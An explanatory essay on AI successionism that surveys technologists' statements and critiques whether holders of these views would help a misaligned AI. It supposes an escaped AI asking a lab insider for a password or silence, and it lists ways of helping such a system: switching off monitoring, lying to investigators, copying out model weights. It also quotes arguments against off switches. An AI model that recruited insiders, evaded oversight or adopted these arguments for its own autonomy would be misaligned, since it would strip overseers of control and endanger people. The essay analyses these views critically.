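# Would technologists who welcome AI as humanity's successor help a misaligned AI?

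## What is AI successionism, and what would count as helping a misaligned AI?

AI successionism is the view that AI should replace humanity as the dominant form of intelligence, or that it would be acceptable if it did, even if humans die out. Some AI researchers and technology executives have expressed versions of this view, and a few dismiss the wish to put humans first as a prejudice. Others in the field worry about what people who hold this view might do if an AI system worked against human control.

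Suppose an employee at a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models) believes that AI should inherit the world. One of the lab's systems has escaped its developers' control and is running on computers it isn't authorized to use. It messages the employee to ask for a password, or perhaps only for a few hours' silence. Most of the worry is that the employee's belief would make them more likely to agree.

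The case is hypothetical, but governments have begun to take its premise seriously. According to the House of Lords Library, in October 2025 Ken McCallum, head of Britain's security service MI5, spoke of the need to study autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or the public did not intend and would reject. It need not be malicious. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio imagines an AI told to fix climate change that designs a virus to kill much of humanity, because its instructions were unclear about what counted as harm and people were the main obstacle. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a different danger, a secretly loyal system that pretends to serve the public while advancing a small group's interests. Anyone who knowingly helps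 that kind of system is helping the people it secretly serves, which is part of the much older problem of human conspiracy.

### Who counts as a successionist

Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) defines successionists as people who think AI is humanity's "rightful heir". On Samuel's account, they also think that AIs could become our moral superiors, that it is therefore wrong to hold AIs down or align them with human values, and that people should hand over the world even if humanity goes extinct. A person can accept only part of this definition. At a symposium in New York in September 2025, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be okay if humans did not survive, since AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. The researcher accepted that humans might be replaced but did not mention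 a duty to bring that about. A definition of successionism should include such people, because the worry that technologists might help a misaligned AI is plainly about them too.

Successionists also differ over which AI they would accept. Conditional successionists want one that meets some standard, such as consciousness or moral wisdom. Daniel Faggella, the AI market researcher who organised the symposium, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. Unconditional successionists hold that any intelligence that prevails over humanity deserves to do so because it prevailed.

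Both kinds can draw on the charge of speciesism, which means favouring a being's interests merely because of its species. The philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975), which criticised people who discount the suffering of animals. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, describes how successionists borrow the moral force of campaigns against racism and speciesism, so that defending humanity looks like bigotry against digital minds. But Singer asks people to give equal weight to equal interests, so the charge has force only if the AI has interests. Even then, a person who rejects speciesism still has to count the interest that some eight billion humans have in staying alive.

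Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to transform themselves, for instance by merging with machines. Transhumanists hope that some version of humanity carries on, which in principle separates them from successionists, but the distinction is less clear in conversation. For example, a biologist at the same symposium wanted AI to work out how best to merge with humans, and then wanted people to "take it off the leash" and let it direct its own evolution and ours.

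The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term does harm by focusing attention on people who would let separate machines displace humanity. This draws attention away from the many others in Silicon Valley who want humanity displaced by transformed humans, either enhanced or uploaded into computers. Torres describes the programme as having two steps, first creating or becoming a new posthuman species and then replacing humanity with it. Some people endorse only the first step and expect ordinary humans to live alongside posthumans. Torres calls this the "coexistence view" and finds it implausible, because posthumans in charge of the world would have no use for ordinary people who kept consuming resources.

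That argument starts from what people want but relies on what Torres expects to result from it. Torres concedes, for example, that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would probably never say publicly that the biological species should die out. Someone who hopes for enhancement and coexistence may be naive about where it leads without wanting anybody gone. Still, Torres is right that counting only AI successionists would miss some people who would be content to see ordinary humans disappear.

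The employee with the message on the screen, though, would have different reasons for helping or refusing depending on their camp. As Torres describes them, people who want to upload their minds are counting on an aligned superintelligence to make it possible. An escaped AI with its own goals would threaten that plan, which gives them a selfish motive to refuse. Tech Policy Press' *Digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity* similarly distinguishes uploading ourselves from building autonomous AIs "entirely separate from us", and places the investor Peter Thiel outside the camp that favours the separate AIs. People inside that camp might see a reason to welcome the escape.

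A handover is a deliberate transfer of control over society to AI, usually with humans surviving under its care. Someone can favour a handover while opposing human extinction, or favour it only under conditions that nobody has yet met. For example, Kulveit, a firm opponent of successionism, allows that a much wiser future humanity might choose some handover after reflection. He accuses successionists of switching between the modest claim that some form of succession may one day be desirable and the bold claim that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. Only the bold claim gives the employee a reason to help the system that has just escaped.

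### Expecting AI to win, and wanting it to

Many people who predict that AI will take over are trying to stop it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* uses the term "extinction doctrine" for the belief that humanity will lose control of superintelligent AI once someone builds it, and will then go extinct or be permanently disempowered. People usually state this belief as a warning. It becomes successionism only when they add that the outcome is right or acceptable.

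Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, put the difference in mathematical form. Their model sets a "pro-human movement", which wants AI to augment people without replacing them, against a movement for unchecked deployment. Each member of the pro-human side must decide whether to pay a cost c to help form a more united front. Unity would raise the side's chance of winning from q₀ to q₁. If B is the present value to the member of a pro-human victory, with future benefits discounted, the member stays out whenever

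B × (q₁ − q₀) < c

A defeatist wants humans to win, so B is positive, but thinks the other side is so strong that q₀ and q₁ are both close to zero. The left-hand side of the inequality is then too small to justify joining. Park and Tegmark call a member "collaborationist" if the member expects to benefit from AI replacement winning. For that member B is negative, so the inequality always holds and the member would stay out even if joining required no sacrifice.

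The defeatist and the collaborationist behave identically when resistance looks hopeless. Evidence that it could succeed gives the defeatist a reason to join, but gives the collaborationist one more reason not to.

The model fits the employee's case imperfectly. B stands for what members expect to gain for themselves, but a successionist might expect to die and approve anyway. More importantly, members in the model can only unite or hold back, while the escaped AI is asking the employee to switch sides and work for it.

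### Believing, speaking, standing aside and helping

"Siding with the machines" can mean thinking AI succession is acceptable, saying so, declining to resist an AI, or actively helping one. Reports often don't distinguish between these.

The employee might hold the opinion for years and tell nobody. Saying it publicly, at a conference or online, is evidence of belief, though people also say such things to provoke or impress. Declining to resist covers much ordinary behaviour, such as refusing to sign a petition, turning down a job in safety research, or reacting with indifference to news that a system has escaped. Active collaboration means knowingly helping an AI gain or keep power against the people entitled to control it. For example, the employee might switch off a monitoring system, lie to investigators, or copy out the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let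 whoever has them run it.

The word "knowingly" in that definition excludes people who are tricked into helping. An employee who falls for a forged email from a supervisor, for example, has helped the AI but has not collaborated with it. Open campaigning for AI rights does not count either, because the campaigner is asking legislators to change the rules, not helping a system break them.

Staying silent at the AI's request is harder to classify because it depends on the person's role. A security engineer whose job is to report the escape, but who keeps quiet because the AI asked, has helped it, while a passer-by who notices something odd and says nothing has only stood aside.

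Welcoming AI as a successor is easily confused with helping a misaligned AI, and two of the best-known surveys of AI risk discuss it alongside malicious use. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) quotes the AI scientist Richard Sutton's advice that "we should not resist succession" in a discussion of malicious actors who might create rogue AIs on purpose. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023) mentions people who see advanced AIs as natural successors to humanity in a paragraph about bad actors and terrorism, with a footnote to a talk by Sutton. Advising people not to resist is advocating that they stand aside. Park and Tegmark quote a stronger line from Sutton, that people should give AIs "every advantage", which leans towards help, but saying this is still quite different from giving a password to an AI that has escaped.

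### Why an AI would have use for people

The UK government's 2023 paper observed that frontier AI operated almost exclusively digitally, and concluded that its most immediate routes to influence were manipulating humans or exploiting software flaws. Bengio similarly argued that a rogue AI with no robotic body could do great harm by influencing human minds. According to Futurism, he told a newspaper two years later that AIs could "get things to be done in the world through people", by persuasion, threats or the manipulation of public opinion.

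Better hacking and robots reduce a misaligned AI's dependence on people but don't remove it. People still approve purchases, hold keys to buildings, sign off on changes to security systems and decide whether to believe an alarm. If the AI is trying to stay hidden, a trusted person telling others that nothing is wrong might help it more than another stolen password.

A misaligned AI could get much of this help by tricking or paying people, so a willing helper matters only for what those methods can't supply as easily. The main advantage of a willing helper is probably that they would keep helping. A bribed employee may sell the secret to someone else, and a deceived one stops helping after discovering the truth. Someone who already knows what the AI is and approves of it winning has no such discovery left to make.

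Several writers have discussed people who might willingly endanger humanity through AI, though mostly by acts other than helping a misaligned system. Bengio's 2023 essay considers people who would build a rogue AI to destroy humanity because of anger, hatred or psychosis. In a 2024 CNBC interview reported by Futurism, Bengio warned of an elite technological "fringe" that wants AI to replace humans. Hendrycks and colleagues list reasons someone might release a dangerous system, including a desire to cause harm, an ideological belief in technological acceleration and a conviction that AIs deserve freedom. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a future in which more people come to desire human extinction, some because they like the idea of a "fresh start" in which AI replaces humans.

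Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe a slower way to lose control. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and they think an ideology urging humanity to leave goal-setting to AIs may soon gain support. A society that adopted it would lose control even if no AI system escaped.

Building or releasing a rogue AI differs from helping one that is already loose. The builder chooses, or tries to choose, the AI's goals, while an employee who helps a loose AI has to accept the goals it already has, perhaps without knowing them. A belief that would justify the builder's project may not justify the employee's help.

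### What would have to be true

For successionist views to change the employee's answer, four conditions have to hold together:

1. The employee sincerely holds the view, and did not merely repeat it for effect.
2. The belief reaches this particular AI. Approval of some wise future machine does not automatically extend to the one asking for a password.
3. The employee is ready to act on the belief, at the risk of prison, of a ruined career and possibly of everyone's life, the employee's own included.
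4. The employee has access to something the AI needs, whether that is a credential, a decision or a colleague's trust.

Some invented figures show how these combine. Suppose 10,000 people have useful access and 2% of them sincerely hold the view. If one in ten of those 200 would extend it to an escaped AI, and one in ten of that group would act, two people remain, which might be enough. If the last two proportions are each one in a hundred instead, the expected number drops to 0.02, which most likely means nobody. An opinion poll can help estimate the 2%, but it is much less useful for estimating the last two proportions, which account for most of the difference.

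The calculation also assumes the AI would approach staff at random. An AI that could read public posts or internal messages would have no reason to do that, and an employee who had argued openly for succession would be among the easiest to find.

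## What have technologists said in favour of AI replacing humanity?

The public case for AI succession goes back at least to 1988, when Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children*. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years and regarded them as humanity's offspring and heirs. The prologue describes a "postbiological" world in which cultural change has "swept away" the human race and its artificial descendants have taken its place. People would benefit from the machines' labour for a time, then "silently fade away" like ageing parents.

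Moravec thought very little would be lost, so he didn't mean this as a warning. He thought the machines would be able to remember almost everything about us, perhaps including the workings of individual minds. He also imagined a robot surgeon copying a living brain into a computer layer by layer, so some people might join their successors. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) groups Moravec with the futurist Ray Kurzweil as promoters of a dream in which technology frees the mind from the body. That description fits the brain surgery but omits Moravec's picture of humans as parents who fade away.

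In his later book *Robot* (1998), Moravec goes further by saying what people should do. People first enjoy a comfortable retirement, funded by taxes on fully automated companies. Moravec accepted that the machines "could displace us from existence", but he called them "ourselves in more potent form". He concluded that people should give the machines "every advantage" and bow out once humans have nothing left to contribute. Moravec wrote "every advantage" first, but critics now usually attribute it to Richard Sutton, who used it in a 2023 talk.

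### Sutton's forecast

Sutton is probably the most eminent scientist to have argued for succession at length. He teaches at the University of Alberta and helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In March 2025 he shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He has discussed succession in public for about ten years. He can seem only to predict it or to urge it on, depending on which talk or interview a critic quotes.

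In a 2015 talk, Sutton asked whether, if "everything fails" and AI kills everyone, it would be "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". In July 2023, in a talk called *AI Succession* for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he said that "we should not resist succession". The journalist Garrison Lovely quoted both remarks in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). Sutton told Lovely in an interview that biological extinction was "not the point" and that human understanding, intelligence and perhaps consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

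Sutton explained why he expects succession in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", and gave a four-part argument:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
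3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Patel was probably too generous in agreeing with all four steps and the conclusion. Stopping succession would require an agreement among the governments and companies capable of building superintelligence, which is hard but much narrower than a consensus on how to run the world. The fourth step also assumes an answer to the main question in AI safety, which is whether a very intelligent system would gain power for itself or use its abilities for the people who direct it. That depends on the goals it has been built to have and how well those people can control it. Sutton's conclusion also includes augmented humans, so a transhumanist who wants people to stay in charge could accept it.

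Even a sound version of this argument would only show that succession is coming. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, makes much the same forecast. According to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, he guessed that AIs "will take over" and that humanity was probably "just a passing stage" in the evolution of intelligence, but said he hoped he was wrong.

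### Why Sutton welcomes it

Sutton told Patel that he encourages people to "think positively" about succession. One reason he gave is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so building an intelligent machine would be a triumph for science and the humanities.

His other reason is based on what he calls "the point of view of the universe". People, animals and plants are replicators, meaning that they copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents can produce an intelligent child while knowing almost nothing about intelligence. Sutton argued that the makers of a designed mind do understand it, so they can change it deliberately and quickly, and it can then design others. He ranks the arrival of designed beings as one of the four great stages of the universe, alongside the formation of stars, the formation of planets and the beginning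 of life, and thinks people should be proud of bringing it about.

Today's AI systems fit this account poorly, because developers train them on large amounts of data and don't understand in detail how they work. The AI developer Connor Leahy told Lovely that the process was more like "poking something in a Petri dish" than writing code. According to The Tech (2026), Sutton's most famous essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that systems that scale with computing power end up far ahead of systems that rely on knowledge programmed in by researchers. People who follow that advice may understand the learning method well but know little about the mind it produces, which would make them closer to parents than to designers by Sutton's own definition.

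Sutton also appeals to kinship. He said people could choose to see AIs as their offspring and celebrate their achievements, or could decide "they're not us" and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship is a weak reason to accept a successor, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments. He thinks the current state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him open to change. Patel pointed out that a Russian unhappy with the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change a revolution would bring before joining it.

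Sutton responded that people should avoid a "feeling of entitlement" about the future. He thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future develop as one wants, and preferred that people work towards goals in their own lives and families. This is a reasonable warning against grand plans, but it applies at least as strongly to building a successor species, which would decide the future for billions of people who have not asked for one.

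### Sutton's conditions

Near the end of the interview, Patel suggested that people could at least give AIs good values, as parents do with children, so that the AIs would be honest and refuse harmful requests. Sutton doubted that there were universal values everyone could agree on, but said that if there is change, "we want it to be voluntary rather than imposed on ...", which he called "a very important point".

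That principle rules out a takeover by force or deception. But it's hard to reconcile with the forecast, because if succession is inevitable, people can't stop it by refusing. Sutton didn't say whose agreement would be needed, or what should happen if most people said no.

That same year, Sutton gave a different condition to the author David A. Price, for a Wall Street Journal essay on people Price called the "Cheerful Apocalyptics". Price asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton said there was nothing "sacred about human DNA" and that most species go extinct eventually. If people were "holding the universe back from being the best universe that it could", he thought their extinction "would be OK". Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* has long extracts from the essay.

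The two conditions would conflict if an AI concluded that humans were holding the universe back and the humans disagreed. One condition would allow the AI to get rid of them, and the other would forbid it. Sutton hasn't said which should take priority, or who would judge whether humanity was in the way, though the AI would have an interest in the answer.

Price thought that the Cheerful Apocalyptics had revived the maxim that might makes right. Sutton gave him some grounds for this by asking on social media why AIs shouldn't be more powerful than people if they become smarter and so able to be. But Sutton also cares whether change is voluntary, which a person who believed only in might would have no reason to do. He seems to hold parts of both the conditional and the unconditional view without having fully worked out how they fit together.

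### Children, citizens and off switches

Sutton's practical proposals are mostly about how people should treat AIs before any succession. He told Price that AIs differ from other inventions because they are like children. "When you have a child," he asked, "would you want a button" to turn them off if they did the wrong thing?

Most parents would say no, but the comparison leaves out a lot. Children are born with roughly the same needs and emotions as other people, and spend years much weaker than the adults around them. Those who grow up to be dangerous also face police, courts and prisons. An off switch could play a similar part for an AI, particularly one powerful enough to ignore those institutions. If the AI had interests of its own, switching it off might be a serious wrong, but that would be a reason to adopt strict rules about using the switch, which people could do without removing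 it.

Sutton had developed the idea further at a University of Toronto conference in 2023. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He proposed that some AIs might be more like citizens than tools, free to choose their own goals, while others, such as self-driving vehicles, would not be. He argued that since people with different goals manage to live together, people and AIs might do the same without perfect alignment. He also cautioned that AIs held in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as our successors.

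Another speaker, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, said there were "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is only plausible if exterminating means killing off a species on purpose. Lovely's article points out that humans have driven hundreds of species extinct, largely by accident. Those animals had no agreement with people to protect them, and people rarely needed anything from them that would have made one worthwhile. Sutton agreed with Agüera y Arcas that the goal was to avoid dominance, but coexistence among humans depends partly on their being roughly equal in power, and Sutton expects AIs to become far more powerful than people.

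Sutton also applies the idea of cooperation to politics. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he argues for "decentralized cooperation" rather than centralised control based on fear, and urges people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In Shanghai in September 2025, he said that certain organisations and people were stoking an exaggerated fear of AI because they benefited from it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). The danger could still be large even if some people do benefit from the fear.

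The 2025 interviews appear to be Sutton's latest detailed statements on succession. The Tech reported that when he lectured at MIT in 2026, the computer scientist Daniela Rus introduced him as a "consistent and provocative voice on the big questions in AI". He is still trying to build the kind of mind he describes. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he has cofounded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to make agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people. They are aiming for a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

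### Schmidhuber's indifferent machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, co-invented LSTM, a type of neural network that was widely used in speech recognition and translation. He has predicted for years that AIs will overtake people and spread through the galaxy. In a 2017 interview with the Guardian, he said they would "pay as much attention to us as we do to ants". He expects advanced AIs to mostly leave Earth, because space suits robots much better than humans and holds far more energy and material than the Earth's thin layer of life. He also thinks they will be more interested in one another than in us.

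Schmidhuber finds this prospect grand rather than tragic. In talks he has advised audiences to stop thinking in terms of "us versus them" and to see humanity as a stepping stone towards greater complexity in the universe. He asks people only to be content with that role.

The comparison to ants is a strange way to reassure people, because humans rarely set out to destroy ants but do pour concrete over them when they want to build something. The first AIs to seek more energy and raw materials would also start on Earth, where the factories and power stations are, and might use much of the planet before leaving.

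### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who organised the New York symposium, is much more demanding about what should succeed humanity. He told Price that humans would not always hold all moral value, but his idea of a worthy successor implies that most possible AIs would be unworthy.

According to Wired's report of an event he held in San Francisco in June 2025, he said a successor must have both consciousness and "autopoiesis", by which he means the ability to evolve and generate new kinds of experience. He argued that most of the value in the universe is still undiscovered, so a successor should be able to find more of it. He also said the current race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is reckless. AGI means AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a person.

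Faggella wants international governance before anyone builds such a system, partly to keep countries from fighting over it and partly to leave time to work out what would be worthy. His *Keeping a Pulse on AGI's Takeoff* introduces a series of interviews on AGI governance and on which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He also told TechTarget, in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, that there should be the right amount of regulation.

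These safeguards separate Faggella from people who would release any powerful AI and let it win, but they're hard to apply. Scientists have no accepted test for consciousness, and an AI trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. If Faggella insists on proof, the handover might never happen, while accepting a strong impression might let a persuasive but unworthy AI pass. The people who would "gladly" hand over control might also be a small group of enthusiasts whose decision everyone else would have to live with.

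### Davis's bootloader

Ginevra Davis's essay in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, published in March 2026, is more melancholy. It takes its central image from posts in which Elon Musk feared that humanity was a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has no more work to do, though it isn't necessarily deleted.

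Davis argues that even with a perfect plan, people can probably do nothing to ensure that superintelligence goes well for them, because by definition it will act in ways they can't conceive of or counter in advance. If digital minds end up controlling most resources, Davis writes, any remaining humans would rightly feel marginalised. But Davis also finds awe in a cosmic process in which humanity has a small, essential part. Davis says that being a bootloader, the small program that starts up a larger one, is "not necessarily bad", because people do it for other people all the time, as immigrants arriving at Ellis Island did.

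The definition of superintelligence doesn't by itself show that people must fail to understand or control one. A chess player can't predict a strong program's next move but can predict that it will try to win, because its programmers gave it that goal. Similarly, people mainly need to know what a superintelligence is trying to do, though they may well fail to find out or to control it. The comparison with immigrants also leaves out that they chose to go and that many had particular children in mind, which made their sacrifice bearable.

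### How the positions compare

| Speaker | Predicted or welcomed? | On what condition? | What happens to living people? | What does the speaker ask of anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | Both | None, since the machines are our descendants | A comfortable retirement, then they fade away; some might be copied into computers | Give the machines every advantage, then bow out |
| Richard Sutton | Both | That change be voluntary; extinction is acceptable if humans are holding the universe back | Augmentation, coexistence or extinction | Don't resist succession; be proud of AIs; allow some of them to choose their own goals |
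| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Both | None | AIs mostly leave for space and lose interest in them | Be content with a small role |
| Daniel Faggella | Welcomed, if the AI is worthy | Consciousness and the ability to generate new value | The successor decides | Stop racing, set up international governance and work out what would be worthy |
| Ginevra Davis | Predicted, with some awe | None | They may survive, but on the margins | Little, since a bootloader's last job is to watch |

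In these statements, none of the five asks anyone to help an AI deceive or escape its developers. Moravec's "every advantage" comes closest, but he was writing about machines that didn't yet exist. Faggella's requests would make it harder to build a successor soon. Sutton has offered the most reasons for leaving AIs uncontrolled, but he has also said that change shouldn't be imposed on people.

Most technologists who favour AI replacing humanity rely on the idea that the universe is heading somewhere and that intelligent machines are the next step. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, objects that this treats humanity as expendable while also giving it an inherently important role in the cosmos. These claims don't strictly contradict each other, because something can be important as a means and expendable afterwards, as scaffolding is. But Landymore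 is right to ask why any of this is a cosmic imperative. Stars came before planets and planets before life, but nobody had a duty to bring about either change, so the order of events doesn't show whether people ought to bring about the next one.

### Bengio's reply

Google's cofounder Larry Page had reportedly called efforts to protect humanity from AI "speciesist". Responding to Page and Sutton, Yoshua Bengio told Lovely, "What they want, I think it's playing dice with humanity's future." He added, "I personally think this should be criminalized."

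Lovely asked Bengio what exactly he wanted to outlaw. Bengio said he meant attempts to build AIs that can overpower people and are deliberately designed to look after their own interests. His proposed ban would apply only to building such AIs, so it would still allow talks in favour of succession, Schmidhuber's forecasts and Davis's essay. Building advanced AIs that choose their own goals, as Sutton proposes, would come much closer to breaking the ban, and building Faggella's worthy successor would probably break it.

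Bengio could make this objection even if he thought a future AI might be wiser or more valuable than people. Someone who risks other people's lives without their permission wrongs them, even if the outcome is good. Sutton's own principle that change should be voluntary leads to the same conclusion, unless the people at risk have agreed to take the risk.

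## Which well-known remarks were sincere, and which were provocation or hearsay?

Bengio was replying to Richard Sutton and Larry Page. Sutton has set out his views himself, in talks and interviews, but the public knows Page's view mostly from people who remember him arguing with Elon Musk at a party. Critics of Silicon Valley also often cite a post that Musk wrote in October 2026, a line from the founding notes of the effective accelerationism movement, and the investor Peter Thiel's hesitation when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive.

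### What Larry Page said to Elon Musk

The earliest detailed account appears to be in *Life 3.0* (2017) by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who was a guest at the party. Musk and his then wife hosted it in California's Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. Over dinner, Page told Tegmark that the question of whether machines would be conscious was a red herring. Later that night, Page and Musk had a long argument about AI while a growing circle of guests listened.

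In Tegmark's summary, Page said that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. If life was to spread through the galaxy, as he thought it should, it would have to be digital. He thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds be free and didn't try to stop or enslave them. His main worries were that "AI paranoia" would delay the spread of digital life and that the military would take over the technology. Musk kept asking why he was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk "specieist", for treating some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon.

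Tegmark wasn't a neutral witness, because six months earlier Musk had pledged to fund an AI safety research programme at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. But he describes Page as thoughtful and friendly, and says that world-leading experts share Page's position, so he doesn't seem to have been trying to make Page look bad.

Other versions followed. Walter Isaacson told the story in his 2023 biography of Musk, which Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* summarises. For the New York Times article *Ego, fear and money*, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) spoke to two people who had been at the party. Musk then told the story under oath in April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded in 2015. Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes him, and The Ringer (2026) also covered his testimony.

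| Version | When and where | What Page reportedly said |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2017 | July 2015, Napa Valley | Digital life is desirable and will almost certainly turn out well; Musk is "specieist" |
| Isaacson, 2023, according to Fox Business | Musk's birthday party in 2013 | Why would it matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence? Musk is "specist" |
| Metz and colleagues, 2023 | July 2015, by a fire pit in Napa Valley | Humans will merge with machines; many kinds of intelligence will compete and the best will win; Musk is a "specieist" |
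| Musk's testimony, 2026, according to Emirates 24/7 | Page's home, according to The Ringer | It would be fine if AI wiped out all humans, so long as AI survives; Musk is a "speciesist" |

The 2015 party is the best-supported setting, because Tegmark gives an exact date and the Times had two guests as sources, although one of them may have been Tegmark. Isaacson dates the quarrel earlier. In his account, as Fortune (2023) retells it, Musk responded by urging Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of the AI lab DeepMind, not to sell to Google, because "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so a quarrel in July 2015 came too late to prompt that plea, but it came just before Musk helped start OpenAI. Musk and Page were friends for over a decade and probably argued about AI more than once, so people may have merged several conversations into one.

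Retellings have added other errors. The Wall Street Journal essay on "Cheerful Apocalyptics", as extracted on Slashdot, dates the conversation to 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out, and has Page arguing that people should "let the best minds win". That line isn't in Tegmark's account of the evening, though the Times reports something close to it.

All the versions agree that Page accused Musk of something like speciesism, but only Musk reports him saying that human extinction would be fine. Tegmark remembers Musk asking nearly the same question as in Musk's account, but he remembers Page expecting a good outcome, which is not the same as saying he would accept extinction. Page may have said both things on different occasions.

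Musk also had a lot to gain from his account of Page. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he was seeking more than $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, and accused OpenAI's leaders of stealing a charity. His case was stronger if he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity from people like Page. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that Savitt spent hours implying that Musk worried most about safety when someone else was in charge. Musk acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, was run for profit.

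Musk can't have invented the insult for the trial, since Tegmark had published it seven years before Musk sued. The line about extinction could still have become exaggerated over a decade of retelling. Testifying under oath makes Musk's account only somewhat more credible, because nobody could easily prove that he had misremembered a private conversation from 2015.

Page seems never to have given his own version in public. According to Fortune, he did once say at a TED event that Musk's plan to go to Mars and "back up humanity" was "a worthy goal". He could have believed that and also wanted digital life to spread through the galaxy, but it would be an odd thing to say if he didn't care whether humans died out.

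### Musk's bootloader posts

Musk has compared humanity to a bootloader in at least three posts, with a different tone each time. In August 2014 he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately becoming more probable. In April 2025, as Arena Magazine records, he wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader", without "hope" or "unfortunately". On 5 October 2026, he wrote that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

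Many readers took the last post as an endorsement of succession. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects several reactions. The AI critic Gary Marcus called it terrifying that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball of OpenAI read Musk as claiming that people are building a successor species. *Elon Musk Has More Empathy for Robots Than Humans* (Novak, 2026) inferred that Musk didn't think saving humanity was important. Novak also noted that Musk leaves out the word "humanity" when he talks about extending "the light of consciousness" beyond Earth. That last point is weak, because in Isaacson's account of the quarrel with Page, Musk specifically called human consciousness a precious flicker of light.

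The context makes the post look more like a quip. In late September, President Trump had ordered that artificial intelligence be renamed "Super Intelligence". Pearl (2026), in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'*, describes Musk announcing on 4 October that he would say "SI" from then on, and agreeing to rename his company, SpaceXAI, to match. A fan then pointed out that Musk had been "calling it SI in 2014", presumably referring to the original boot loader post, and Musk replied with the new post, reworking his old line as part of a joke about the name.

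Read literally, the sentence describes what success would be for a bootloader, without saying that humanity should be one. Superintelligence could also be sent to the stars without people dying out or staying behind. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence Could Mean Success* (2026) took the middle view that Musk had recast his old warning in happier terms while keeping his concerns about safety. Musk also had a commercial reason to sound cheerful, because he runs a company that makes both rockets and AI.

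Musk's other statements that year suggest that he didn't want humans gone. In April he told the jury that AI "could kill us all". *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (Wright, 2026) reports that in September he endorsed Dario Amodei's call for the leading labs to slow down. But he may have stopped expecting people to stay in charge. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in court he compared AI to a "very smart child" whom nobody can control once it grows up, though its parents can teach it honesty and integrity first. Sutton also compares AIs to children, and Musk seems to share much of Sutton's forecast but fear the outcome more.

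Musk doesn't appear to have explained the post since. A few days later he praised Anthropic for banning cruelty towards its models, writing that "cruelty to something that believes it is experiencing pain is not ok". Ball linked this to the bootloader post and took it as a sign that Musk thinks AIs matter morally. Perhaps he does, but many people think animals matter morally and still want humans to stay in charge, so this wouldn't show that he welcomes AI as humanity's successor.

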